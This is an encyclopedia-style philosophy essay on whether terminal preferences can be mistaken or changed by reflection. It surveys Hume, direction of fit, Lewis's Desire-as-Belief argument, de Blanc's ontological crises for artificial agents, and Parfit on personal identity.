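# Terminal Preferences: Whether Facts Can Show Them Mistaken and Reflection Can Change Them

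## Terminal preferences and what it would mean for facts to bear on them

A terminal preference is a preference for something for its own sake, while an instrumental preference is a preference for something as a means to something else. Facts plainly bear on instrumental preferences. For example, a person who wants a pill to cure a headache has made a mistake if the pill does nothing for headaches. Philosophers have long disputed whether facts can bear on terminal preferences in a comparable way. This question belongs partly to metaethics, which studies what value is and whether there are facts about it, and partly to the theory of practical reason, which studies how agents should decide what to pursue and do. A related dispute is whether an agent can endorse, revise or abandon a terminal preference by reflecting on it. Philosophers also call terminal preferences "intrinsic desires", "final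 ends" or "terminal goals", and for most purposes the terms are interchangeable.

### Means and ends

David Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry* (1751), imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. Avoiding pain is "an ultimate end, and is never referred to any other object". His preferences for exercise and health are instrumental, and his preference for being free of pain is terminal. Hume adds that the man might instead have answered that he wants health so that he can work, wants to work so that he can earn money, and wants money for the pleasure it buys. This chain ends with pleasure, and Hume thinks every such chain must end somewhere, since people cannot want each thing for the sake of another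 forever.

This regress argument shows that people must want some things for no further purpose. It does not establish Hume's conclusion that the man can give no reason at all for hating pain. Someone who wants to avoid pain for no further purpose might still give a reason for wanting this by describing what pain is like. In *Rationality and Reasons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (2001) defends a theory on which the facts that make an aim worth achieving give people reasons both to have the aim and to act on it.

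A person can want the same thing both for its own sake and as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. The entry also describes "realizer" desires, which are for an instance of what a person wants rather than a means to it. Someone who values civility, for example, may want to refrain from yelling at a drunk in the street because refraining is itself civil behaviour.

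The standard mathematical description of preferences contains none of this structure. A utility function *u* assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent prefers A to B exactly when *u*(A) is greater than *u*(B). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if an agent's preferences among gambles are consistent enough, the numbers also capture how strong the preferences are. For example, a woman might like best to be healthy and run, and like least to be ill and not run. We can assign these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between the certainty of being healthy without running and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst, then health without running has a utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and running adds 0.2 to a healthy life.

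We cannot tell from the 0.2 why she wants to run. She may love running for itself, or she may love the company of her running club, which is not on the list of outcomes. Adding company to the list would settle that doubt, but the same doubt would arise about anything the longer list leaves out. Two agents can therefore have the same utility function over the same outcomes and still differ in what they want for its own sake.

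### Being caused and being answerable to facts

According to one quick argument, terminal preferences cannot be mistaken because genes, upbringing and brain chemistry produce them. The products of physical processes, on this view, simply occur and have nothing to get right or wrong.

The argument fails, because it would apply equally to beliefs. Suppose someone sees a wet window and comes to believe that it is raining. Her belief forms through a physical process in which light reaches her eyes and neurons fire. But if the water came from a neighbour's hose and it isn't raining, her belief is still mistaken. Call a mental state *answerable to facts* if it counts as mistaken or defective when the facts are a certain way. Beliefs and headaches both have physical causes, but only beliefs are answerable to facts. So showing that preferences have physical causes doesn't settle whether they are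 answerable to facts.

In *Of liberty and necessity*, Hume argues that human choices follow from motives and circumstances as regularly as physical events follow from their causes. A prisoner on the way to the scaffold, for example, foresees his death as surely from the loyalty of his guards as from the working of the axe. But Hume never doubted that beliefs can be false, however regular their causes. So when he denies that a desire can conflict with truth, he needs a reason other than that desires are caused.

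The word "reason" can cause the same confusion, since it can refer to what explains an attitude or to what supports it. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude. Parfit thinks no deeper definition is possible, and offers an example instead. A hotel guest falsely believes that the building is on fire and jumps into a canal. His belief explains the jump and makes it rational, but nothing counted in favour of jumping. If the canal was frozen and he failed to notice, he had a normative reason to stay where he was, but it could not have motivated him because he did not know about the ice.

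### Hume's argument

The classic argument that facts cannot show terminal preferences to be mistaken comes from Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argues against the traditional view that reason and passion conflict and that reason ought to win. He uses "passion" broadly, to cover desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger and hope.

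Hume begins by saying that reasoning can either trace relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or discover causes and effects. Neither moves anyone who does not already care about something. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what sum will pay his debts, and if he were indifferent to the debts and to everything connected with them, the total would not move him to act. Hume infers that reason alone never produces an impulse to act. Since only a contrary impulse could hold a passion back, he also infers that reason alone never opposes a passion. This is the context of his remark that reason is "the slave of the passions".

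So far the argument concerns what can push against what. Hume then turns to what a passion is, and this second argument is the one that bears on whether a preference can be mistaken. Lee (2010), in *The "original existence" argument*, lays it out premise by premise. In plainer words:

1. A state is contrary to reason only if it represents something and fails to resemble what it represents.
2. A passion is an "original existence".
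3. An original existence is not a copy of anything.
4. What is not a copy does not represent.

Hume concludes that no passion is contrary to reason, because passions, unlike beliefs, do not represent anything and so cannot misrepresent it. He writes that in being angry he no more refers to some other object than in being thirsty, or sick, or over five feet tall. In Book 3 of the *Treatise* he repeats the point, extends it to volitions and actions, and uses it to deny that morality comes from reason. Philosophers now often make a similar contrast in terms of "direction of fit": beliefs are supposed to match the world, while the world is to be made to match desires.

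Many critics have scorned the comparison with height, since people are angry *at* someone and want *something*. In *The Simple Duality*, Qu reports that Terence Penelhum found the passage "wildly implausible", Annette Baier called it "one very silly paragraph", and Robert Fogelin thought it a "disaster". On Qu's more charitable reading, Hume holds that one thing represents another only if it resembles it and derives from it causally. Anger at John is directed at John without being a picture of him, and Hume's argument requires only that passions are not pictures. This reading is plausible, but it relies on the idea that Humean representation is a kind of copying. Cottrell argues in *Representation and Copying in Hume's Treatise and Later Works* that interpretations of that type do not fit what Hume writes about the passions elsewhere.

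Even if Qu is right about Hume, the defence makes premise 4 depend on a narrow notion of representation. A philosopher with a looser notion, on which a wish for peace represents peace, will reject the premise, though representing peace would not by itself make the wish false in wartime. Premise 1 matters more, because it equates being contrary to reason with misrepresenting something. A critic can accept everything Hume claims about the nature of passions and still hold that there are other ways to be contrary to reason.

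### When a passion is unreasonable

Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable in two senses. In one, the passion rests on the supposition that something exists when it does not, as when a person fears a burglar and the house is empty. In the other, a person acting on a passion misjudges causes and effects and so chooses means that will not achieve the end. Both involve a false judgement, and Hume insists that, strictly speaking, only the judgement is unreasonable. Where there is no such error, the passion cannot be called unreasonable even in these senses. His best-known example is that it is "not contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He says the same of choosing one's own ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness, and of preferring what one admits to be one's lesser good.

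Hume uses a piece of fruit to illustrate how facts can change a preference. He may want it because he expects it to taste excellent, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases". The example can be read in two ways, both consistent with Hume's position. On the first reading, he wanted the fruit only as a way of getting the taste, so the news removes an instrumental preference and leaves his terminal preference for pleasant tastes untouched. On the second, he wanted the fruit for itself, but would not have gone on wanting it if he hadn't expected it to taste excellent. The news then removes a terminal preference by removing the belief that sustained it, but it shows only that belief about flavour to be mistaken.

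Hume is less convincing when he claims, as a generalisation, that people's passions give way "without any opposition" once they see that a supposition is false or a means inadequate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives a counterexample from John Broome. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that the window is the only way out. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false belief, but he is clearly irrational. Conversely, a driver who wants to reach Memphis and falsely believes that a certain road leads there is not irrational for staying on it. Together, these cases suggest that Hume's two senses do not exhaust the ways in which a person's wants and choices can go wrong.

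Broome's example concerns means, however, so a defender of Hume can concede it without changing their view of ends. The modern *Humean view* takes roughly this position. It holds that an agent's reasons depend on its desires and that reason alone cannot condemn a terminal preference. Hume himself may have accepted only the second claim. He wrote that a man who ruins himself against his own strongest desires need not be acting contrary to reason, whereas on the desire-based theories now named after Hume, that man has gone wrong. Some interpreters conclude that Hume was a sceptic about practical reason altogether, but others dispute this.

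Many people find Hume's claim about ends hard to accept. Piper, in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, cites John Rawls's example of a man who wants nothing more than to count blades of grass. The man need not be wrong about how many blades there are or what counting them will bring. His end still strikes most people as irrational in some further sense, which Hume's account does not allow.

### Positions on value, and three questions

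Whether there is such a sense depends partly on what sort of facts there are about value and reasons.

*Naturalism* is the view that these are natural facts, the kind that science and ordinary observation describe. Parfit discusses and rejects one naturalist proposal, that having a reason to do something just is the fact that doing it might help to fulfil a present desire.

*Non-naturalism* is the view that some facts about value or reasons are not natural facts and cannot be reduced to them. G. E. Moore, for instance, held that a thing's natural properties can give it the non-natural property of being good.

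*Anti-realism* here means the view that there are no facts about value independent of what agents value or would value.

These labels do not reliably predict how someone will judge the man who counts grass. A naturalist who accepts the proposal about present desires will find nothing wrong with his end, while an anti-realist might object to it if the man would drop it on learning more about himself.

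It also matters which question the verdict is meant to answer: whether the man's preference is true or false in the way a belief is, whether it fails some other standard, or whether he would give it up if he reflected.

A preference might be neither true nor false and still be defective in some way, just as a chess move can be a blunder without being false. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has no false preference, but most decision theorists would call the set defective. Verdejo (2020), in *Norms for pure desire*, describes a broadly Humean consensus that desires as such are free of rational constraints, and notes that it is in tension with the coherence people expect of one another's attitudes. It is hard to say where a standard for a single terminal preference would come from. A chess move is a blunder because of the aim of winning, but a terminal preference,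 by definition, serves no further aim.

Predicting how reflection would change a preference is not enough to show whether the preference is mistaken. The man might stop counting grass because an hour of introspection left him too depressed to go outside, which would not be evidence that counting grass was a mistake. Or he might learn every relevant fact, think carefully, and go back to the lawn. Hume would then have no grounds for criticizing him, but Parfit could still argue that if nothing about counting grass makes it worth doing, the man has no reason to want to spend his life on it, however settled his preference has become.

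## Whether a desire can be true or false

Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration of direction of fit in 1957. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down everything he buys. If tea is on the list and the man buys coffee instead, Anscombe says that "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance". If the detective then writes down "tea", that mistake is in the record. Beliefs resemble the record, so someone who believes that it is raining on a dry day should give up the belief. Someone who wants rain on a dry day has made no such mistake, because desires resemble the list.

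The story does not explain what makes a state of mind more like a list than a record. Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, tried to explain this without metaphor. Roughly, a belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person seems to perceive that *p* is false, while a desire that *p* tends to survive and to move the person to make *p* true. For example, a cook who sees that the kettle is empty stops believing that it is full, but if she wants it to be full, she goes on wanting this and fills it.

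*Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp 2001) gives examples that do not fit this description. Sue, a fair-weather football fan, wants the San Francisco 49ers to win, but her desire disappears whenever they start losing, so by Smith's test it looks like a belief. Nicole concedes that the evil in the world makes it appear that God does not exist, but she remains sure that God exists. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry.

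The driver's case suggests that the test will be hard to repair. The apparent puddles would change her mind only if she took the appearance to be accurate, and doing that is itself having a belief. An account of what beliefs are is circular if it relies on beliefs.

Another option is to describe how beliefs and desires ought to behave instead of how they do. Gregory (2012), in *Changing Direction on Direction of Fit*, defends such an account. The simplest version is that people ought to believe *p* only if *p* is true, but may properly desire *p* even if it is not. Sobel and Copp object that this presupposes the difference it is meant to explain, between a state that can be true and a state that can only be satisfied. This kind of account also makes direction of fit a poor argument for Hume's conclusion, because anyone who starts from the norm that a desire is never at fault for failing to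 match the world has assumed much of what Hume set out to prove.

Smith answers some of the counterexamples by suggesting that someone who desires a thing will also be willing to buy tickets in a lottery with that thing as the prize. But Sue wants the 49ers to win by outplaying their opponents, as Sobel and Copp point out, and no lottery could award her that. A Humean does better to stop trying to define belief and desire. According to Sobel and Copp, Lloyd Humberstone never read Smith as offering a definition, and on that reading the circularity is harmless. The Humean can then still point out that dry weather does not make a desire for rain false, whatever desires turn out to be.

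This observation is correct, but it proves less than Hume wanted. It shows only that a desire for *p* is not false merely because *p* is false. The desire might be false for another reason. Perhaps wanting rain involves thinking that rain would be good, and that thought could be wrong. Smith himself does not treat direction of fit as settling the question. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), he is still looking for a basis for people to criticise one another's intrinsic desires.

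### Seeing something as good

The *guise of the good* is the view that people want only what they see as good in some respect. One modern version compares desires to perceptual appearances. To want something is for it to seem good, much as a stick in water seems bent even to someone who knows it is straight. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes a man who keeps reading computer advertisements and noticing features that seem to count in favour of a new machine, although he judges that he has no reason to buy one. On this view, a desire can misrepresent its object, and a person can know this and still have the desire.

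In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Gregory defends the bolder view that to desire to do something just is to believe that one has a normative reason to do it. If so, desires are true or false like other beliefs, and a desire is false when the reason does not exist.

Direction of fit seems to rule out true or false desires, since apparently no state can be meant both to match the world and to make the world match it. Gregory replies that one state can do both, because the two roles conflict only when they involve the same proposition. A woman who wants to read a novel believes that she has a reason to read it, and this belief ought to match the facts. The same state also moves her to make a different proposition true, namely that she reads it.

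Gregory takes desires to be beliefs about reasons rather than beliefs about goodness, because some people seem to want what is bad. Satan wants to do evil because it is evil, and a man overcome by guilt may want his own life to go worse. It would be odd to say that either believes these things are good, but each may well believe he has a reason to pursue them.

Hunger is a harder test because it seems to be a desire to eat that people feel whatever they believe. Gregory distinguishes the feeling of hunger from the desire for food. People who are not hungry may want dessert for its taste, and someone on a religious fast may be hungry without wanting to eat. On this account, people usually want to eat because they take their hunger to be a reason for eating. The distinction works well for dessert but less well for the fast, since many people who fast would say that they badly want to eat and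 are resisting.

Weakness of will raises a similar difficulty. Gregory imagines Sally, who keeps smoking even though she knows she has very good reasons to stop. If desires are beliefs about reasons, she must want to stop. Gregory accepts this and says she lacks motivation. On his view, desires have the power to motivate, as beer has the power to make people drunk, but neither always has that effect. Amy, a heroin addict, has the opposite problem, since she craves a drug she believes she has very little reason to take. Gregory suggests that a weak desire may be motivating her more strongly than it should, that a drive or compulsion may be moving her instead, or that both may be moving her, along with a wish to avoid withdrawal.

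These replies make the theory consistent with the cases, but only by classifying any strong urge without a matching belief about reasons as a feeling, a drive or surplus motivation rather than a desire. Gregory is willing to say the same of animals. Perhaps a cat believes in some minimal way that it has a reason to drink milk, or perhaps it has only drives. A Humean can answer that some of these drives are for things people most obviously want for their own sake, such as relief from thirst. If the theory doesn't count these drives as desires, it doesn't show that those wants can be false.

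The main evidence for the theory is that desires respond to evidence about reasons. A man who is shown that there are no good reasons to vote Conservative may stop wanting to. A woman offered a spare plane ticket to China will think about the sights, the food and the weather before saying whether she wants it. Gregory uses similar cases against the view that desires are appearances. A trailer makes *Conan the Barbarian* look thrilling, but friends and reviewers report that it is terrible, so Gregory does not much want to see it. Gregory does want to see *The King's Speech* on their recommendation, even though it looks dull.

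All of these look like instrumental preferences. People mostly want to vote for a party because of what it will do, and to see a film because they expect to enjoy it. Neil Sinhababu, who defends a Humean theory, holds that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises, and the examples don't contradict this. A better counterexample would be someone who wanted a thing for its own sake and stopped wanting it simply because they saw that there was no reason to want it.

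If Gregory is right that desires are beliefs about reasons, terminal preferences can be false only if wanting to do something for its own sake is not always enough to give a person a reason to do it. Suppose it were always enough, as a simple Humean might hold. Then a man who believed he had a reason to count blades of grass would be right, because having that belief would be the same as wanting to count them, and wanting to would give him a reason.

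### Lewis's argument against "Desire as Belief"

David Lewis, in two papers from 1988 and 1996, asked whether a link between desire and belief about goodness could survive translation into decision theory. He considered a simple version of the link, which he called "Desire as Belief". A rational agent desires something exactly to the degree that she believes it to be good:

V(A) = C(A is good)

Here A is a proposition, such as "it will rain tomorrow". C is the agent's *credence*, her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and V measures, on the same scale, how desirable she finds A. For simplicity, A is either good or not good, with no degrees in between.

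Lewis took his account of V from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey. The desirability of A is the average value of the different ways in which A might come true, weighted by how likely each of them is given A. Possibilities in which A does not come true therefore play no part in V(A). In the form that Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, sets out, the argument then runs as follows:

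1. By Desire as Belief, V(A) = C(A is good).
2. Suppose that the agent learns that A is true, and nothing else. Her new credence in each proposition is her old credence in it given A. The weights in V(A) were already conditional on A, so they do not change, and neither does V(A).
3. Desire as Belief must still hold after she has learned this. Her credence that A is good is now C(A is good, given A), so V(A) = C(A is good, given A).
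4. It follows that C(A is good) = C(A is good, given A).

The last line means that the goodness of A must be probabilistically independent of A, so learning that A is true must not change the agent's credence that A is good. Her credences can easily meet this condition at a particular moment, but ordinary changes of mind will destroy the independence.

Suppose A is rain tomorrow. A gardener starts with the credences in the middle column of the table, then hears that if tomorrow is dry, the rest of the month probably will be too. This gives her no new information about what happens if it rains. But it makes her more confident that, if tomorrow is dry, rain would have been good, so she moves 0.1 from the fourth row to the third.

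| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, and rain is good | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rain, and rain is not good | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No rain, and rain is good | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| No rain, and rain is not good | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C(rain is good) | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C(rain is good, given rain) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Before the forecast, her credence that rain is good is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and her credence that it is good given rain is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. After the forecast, her credence that rain is good is 0.7, but her credence that it is good given rain is still 0.6. Desire as Belief requires V(A) to equal both credences.

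Learning a single proposition with certainty can also make the two credences differ. If the gardener had started with the credences in the middle column and learned only that either it will rain or rain would be good, she would have ruled out the fourth row and scaled up the others. Her credence that rain is good would have risen to 0.75, while her credence that it is good given rain would have stayed at 0.6. Only agents in special cases avoid this, such as one who has already ruled out one of the four possibilities.

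Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, consider replacing Jeffrey's theory with causal decision theory, which weights outcomes by how likely they would be if A came about. Learning A can then change A's value, so the second step fails. Williams shows, however, that a similar argument works on some common versions of causal decision theory. He prefers to question whether an agent can always learn a plain fact such as A without changing any of her views about what is good.

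In *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Campbell (2017) argues that Lewis begs the question. Campbell claims that if Desire as Belief is true, the credence that A is good is really the conditional credence that something good happens given A. That credence would automatically be independent of A, and credences like the gardener's would be impossible. This reply conflicts with another of Lewis's results, that no proposition's credence can always match a conditional credence in this way. Campbell answers that this second result is controversial.

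### Three ways of changing the thesis

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, gives up the claim that desire matches the credence that A is good. On his alternative, a rational person desires A to the degree that she expects the world to be good if A is true:

V(A) = the sum, over every degree of goodness *i*, of *i* × C(the world is good to degree *i*, given A)

For example, suppose a woman is thinking of moving to the coast. Given that she moves, she thinks it 50% likely that the world will be good to degree 10, 30% likely that it will be good to degree 4, and 20% likely that it will be good to degree 0. Her desire to move should then have a strength of 5 + 1.2 + 0 = 6.2. Every credence in the formula is conditional on A, so the strength of the desire need not stay equal to any unconditional credence. Lewis did not object to views of this form. Campbell notes that Lewis discusses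 a version with a single objective good, calls it "comparatively simple and unproblematic", and does not try to refute it.

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, keep Lewis's equation and change what "good" means. Lewis assumes that *A is good* is the same proposition for every agent at every time, and that an agent's credence in it must always match V(A). Hájek and Pettit let the proposition vary with the agent's state of mind, as the proposition expressed by "I am hungry" varies with the speaker. On one such theory, "rain is good" means that the speaker approves of rain. When the gardener's credences shift, the sentence may then express a different proposition, and her credence in that proposition may still match her desire.

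Lewis anticipated this move and thought it too easy. If any proposition may serve as *A is good*, some proposition will nearly always have the right credence. Hájek and Pettit answer that "an easy victory is still a victory", and that respectable ethical theories make goodness or rightness vary in this way. An awkward consequence of their reply is that if John means that he approves of rain and Mary means that she does not, they are not contradicting each other. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume they are similarly minded can still treat such a difference as a sign that something has gone wrong.

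This theory of "good" is a disappointing way to show that desires can be false, because the belief that matches John's desire is about John. If that belief is false, he has misjudged his own attitudes but may have made no mistake about rain. Other versions avoid this result. In one that Hájek and Pettit describe, goodness is the same for everyone, and the right option is the one that produces the most expected goodness by the agent's own probabilities.

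Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, dispute the second step of Lewis's argument, which assumes that learning A leaves its desirability unchanged. They call this assumption Invariance and argue that it conflicts with Jeffrey's theory as usually understood. In that theory, V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. Once someone is certain of A, it is no longer news to her, so its desirability falls to zero.

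Suppose a woman has a 10% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and losing is worth 0. She expects 10 on average, so news of a win would be worth 90 to her and news of a loss −10. If her chance rises to 99%, she expects 99, so news of a win would be worth only 1 and news of a loss −99. Her desire to win, measured by the value of news of a win, has fallen from 90 to 1.

Lewis defended Invariance by considering possibilities so detailed that they include all the facts about what is good. He wrote that if pain were the only good and everyone were about to suffer forever, he would have to call that possibility good, however sure he was that pain is not in fact good. Learning something new would not change this judgment, because the possibility already specifies what is good. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this defence requires propositions about their own goodness, and that one can accept "rain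 would be good" without accepting such propositions. They cite a model from Bradley and List's *Desire-as-belief revisited* (2008), which separates factual from evaluative possibilities and does not require such propositions.

The strength of this objection depends on what V measures. In the lottery, the gap between winning and losing stays at 100, and the woman prefers winning as much as before. If we score the two outcomes at a constant 100 and 0, Invariance is true and Lewis's argument works. Bradley and Stefánsson stress that the ranking of outcomes can stay fixed while the numbers change. So the failure of Invariance comes from measuring desires against expectations, and has little to do with terminal preferences changing when people learn things.

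Bradley and Stefánsson do not defend Lewis's simple thesis, Desire as Belief, because it has no room for degrees of goodness. Suppose that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard and will drown without help. A man on the boat has a credence of 0.95 that it would be good for Ann to be saved, and he finds it about twice as desirable that both are saved as that Ann is. Desire as Belief would then require him to have a credence of about 1.9 that it would be good for both to be saved, which is impossible. Broome's formula allows for degrees of goodness, and Bradley and Stefánsson show that it follows from Jeffrey's theory, provided that the propositions about how good the world is can shift as the agent learns.

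### What the result rules out

Lewis's argument shows that if learning A does not change how desirable A is, the strength of a rational agent's desire for A cannot equal the agent's credence in a fixed proposition, *A is good*, through every change of mind. Lewis extended the argument to degrees of goodness, so adding degrees does not avoid it. The extended argument would also threaten Gregory's theory if the strength of a desire had to equal the expected strength of a reason, with the proposition about the reason fixed in the same way. Gregory leaves that objection for another occasion.

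The argument does not show that desire and belief about the good are unconnected. Humeans and anti-Humeans can both accept Broome's formula as a requirement of rationality. Humeans can still insist that desires and beliefs are separate states, which fail to match in people who are less than rational. Broome thinks the two sides disagree about what makes a world good, since Humeans think this ultimately depends on what people desire and anti-Humeans do not.

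That disagreement also determines what kind of mistake a terminal preference could involve. If how good a world is for the man who counts grass depends only on his desires, he can be wrong only about whether a life of counting would satisfy them. If goodness does not depend on anyone's desires, as non-naturalists such as Moore believe, he could know every ordinary fact about the lawn and himself and still be wrong about how good counting is. Hume could reply, as he did about the fruit, that only the man's belief is false. To conclude that his desire is false too, we would need Gregory's claim that the desire is itself a belief.

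## When a preference is about something that does not exist

Suppose a nun wants to serve God for its own sake. After thirty years in a convent, she stops believing that God exists. Hume would let us call her devotion unreasonable in a loose sense, because it was based on a false belief that God exists. But this doesn't settle what she should want now. She has learned that nothing she could do would count as serving God, but not that serving him would be bad.

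We could say that she still has her preference but that it no longer helps her choose. Suppose she gives a utility of 1 to any life in which she serves God and 0 to any other. Once she is certain that there is no God, every life open to her has a utility of 0, and she has no basis for choosing among them. If she merely doubts that God exists, the expected utility of each option is her credence that he exists multiplied by the chance that the option would serve him if he did. Lowering her credence from 0.9 to 0.0001 shrinks all these utilities in the same proportion, so she would go on living exactly as before. People who lose their faith often live differently afterwards, which suggests that serving God was not the only thing they wanted.

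*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a formalism that can describe someone with several wants. A person's "ontology" specifies how much of each feature is present in a possible course of events, and a separate set of weights specifies how much the person likes each feature. Suppose the nun gives serving God a weight of 10 and company a weight of 2. Staying in the convent offers full service and half the company she would like, for a total of 10 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 11. Moving in with her sister offers less service and more company, for a total of 10 × 0.3 + 2 × 1 = 5. When she stops believing in God, the service term falls to 0 in both lives. The convent is now worth 1 and her sister's house 2, so she should move, even though her weights have not changed.

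The nun can at least understand her old aim and see that nothing meets it. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes agents in a worse position. Suppose an artificial agent wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the motion of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. Its utility function still assigns numbers to arrangements of atoms, but its new theory may not mention atoms at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent could avoid it by caring only about its own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theory changes. A nun who wanted only the feeling of God's presence could likewise keep her aim after losing her faith. But de Blanc rejects this because people who build agents usually want them to change the world, and sensory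 inputs are only a proxy for that.

### Carrying a utility function to a new model

De Blanc proposes a procedure for agents whose models of the world have finitely many states. Each model gives the probability that an action *x* leads from one state to another, which we can write as *T*₀ˣ for the old model and *T*₁ˣ for the new one. It also gives the probability of each observation in each state, written *A*₀ and *A*₁. The agent looks for a mapping φ that assigns every new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state *s* is then an average of old utilities:

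U₁(*s*) = the sum, over every old state *t*, of φ(*t*, given *s*) × U₀(*t*)

A good mapping should preserve structure. If the two models differ only in the names of their states, φ should pair each state with its counterpart, and if the models are nearly the same, φ should come close to doing so. To measure this, de Blanc adds a second mapping, ψ, from old states to new ones. The agent can then predict an action's effect either directly in the new model or by translating its state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. The better the mappings, the more closely the two predictions agree.

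De Blanc measures disagreement between a distribution *p* and an approximation *q* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of *p*ᵢ × ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) over all outcomes. It is 0 when the two match, and it grows as *q* gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under *p*. The agent chooses φ and ψ to minimise the total disagreement about actions and observations, in both directions:

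Σₓ D(*T*₁ˣ ‖ ψ*T*₀ˣφ) + D(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ D(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣψ) + D(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ)

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best mapping from ten runs of a search program, and the resulting utilities for this agent and for one that had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares.

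| New square | Old square | Utility if the agent wanted old square 4 | Utility if it wanted old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the agent moves right from new square 4. The new model predicts that it will land on new square 5. To get a prediction from the old model, we translate new square 4 to old square 3. Moving right then leads to old square 4, which translates back to new square 5, so the predictions agree exactly. If the agent moves right from new square 2, the new model predicts new square 3. The old model predicts old square 3, which ψ translates to new square 3 with a probability of only 0.283, so this move adds −ln 0.283, or about 1.26, to the total disagreement.

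The middle square has no single counterpart among the old squares. Because the corridor is symmetrical, a mapping that sends the middle square entirely to old square 2 fits exactly as well as its mirror image, which sends it entirely to old square 3. The tie doesn't affect the agent that wants to stand at the right end, since both old squares are worth 0 to it. For the agent that wanted old square 3, the middle square is worth 0 under one mapping and the maximum under the other. The search program found an even split, which gives a utility of about a half, but nothing about the corridor shows that standing in the middle is half of what the agent wanted.

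In other cases, an even split is a poor fit. Suppose a woman wants a charm to be blessed and believes that pressing its button switches it between blessed and cursed, which look the same. She then learns that the button only flips a magnet inside, and that she can't see which way up the magnet is. Matching "north up" with "blessed" reproduces every prediction and scores a perfect 0, but so does matching "north up" with "cursed". An even split scores worse, at about 2.8. The procedure therefore yields two best mappings with opposite advice.

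A more serious problem is that φ gives every new state some counterpart among the old ones, so the procedure can never show that nothing in the new model is what the agent wanted. Suppose the nun never expected God to answer her prayers in any way she could observe. Her old model, in which God hears her, and her new one, in which nobody does, then make the same predictions about what she will do and see. The best mapping pairs praying to God with praying to nobody, so by this method she should value prayer as much as before, which seems to leave out what she has lost. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and hopes others will develop better ones, but any method that compares only actions and observations will have this problem.

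### Concern for one's own future

Most people want to go on living, many of them for its own sake. In *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995), Parfit argues that this concern may rest on a false picture of what a person is. People tend to assume that whether they will exist tomorrow is a deep, all-or-nothing fact. Parfit thinks this could be true only if people were something like souls, and that there is no good evidence for souls. On his view, which he calls Reductionism, a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and a series of thoughts, experiences and other events.

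Parfit imagines surgeons replacing some percentage of his cells with exact duplicates in a single operation. If they replace none, the person who wakes up is Parfit. If they replace all of them, many people would call the result a mere copy. If there were always an all-or-nothing fact about whether the person is Parfit, there would have to be a sharp borderline between these cases, where replacing a few more cells makes the difference between life and death. Nobody could find that borderline, because the person who woke up would always believe that he was Parfit. Parfit concludes that in the middle cases we could know everything that will happen and still be unsure whether to call the person by his name, which is a question about language.

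His argument that identity does not matter in itself has two premises:

1. The fact that someone is the same person over time is nothing more than a set of other facts, about bodies and minds.
2. When a fact is nothing more than a set of other facts, only the facts in that set can matter, rationally or morally.

To illustrate the second premise, Parfit imagines that all his brain cells have a fatal defect. In one treatment, surgeons replace a hundredth of his brain in each of a hundred operations. In the other, they remove the whole brain before inserting the same new cells. Someone who thinks that a person survives only if the brain does will say that Parfit survives the first treatment, as a ship survives the replacement of its planks, and dies in the second. But the treatments differ only in the order in which surgeons remove old cells and insert new ones, and it is hard to see why that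 should matter.

Parfit also imagines that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body. Two people wake up, each psychologically just like him. They cannot both be him, since they are two people, and neither is a better candidate than the other. Yet if only one half had survived, he would have lived on in that body, and he is related to each of the two people just as he would have been to that sole survivor. He concludes that the operation preserves what matters in survival, which is mostly psychological continuity, even though neither person is him.

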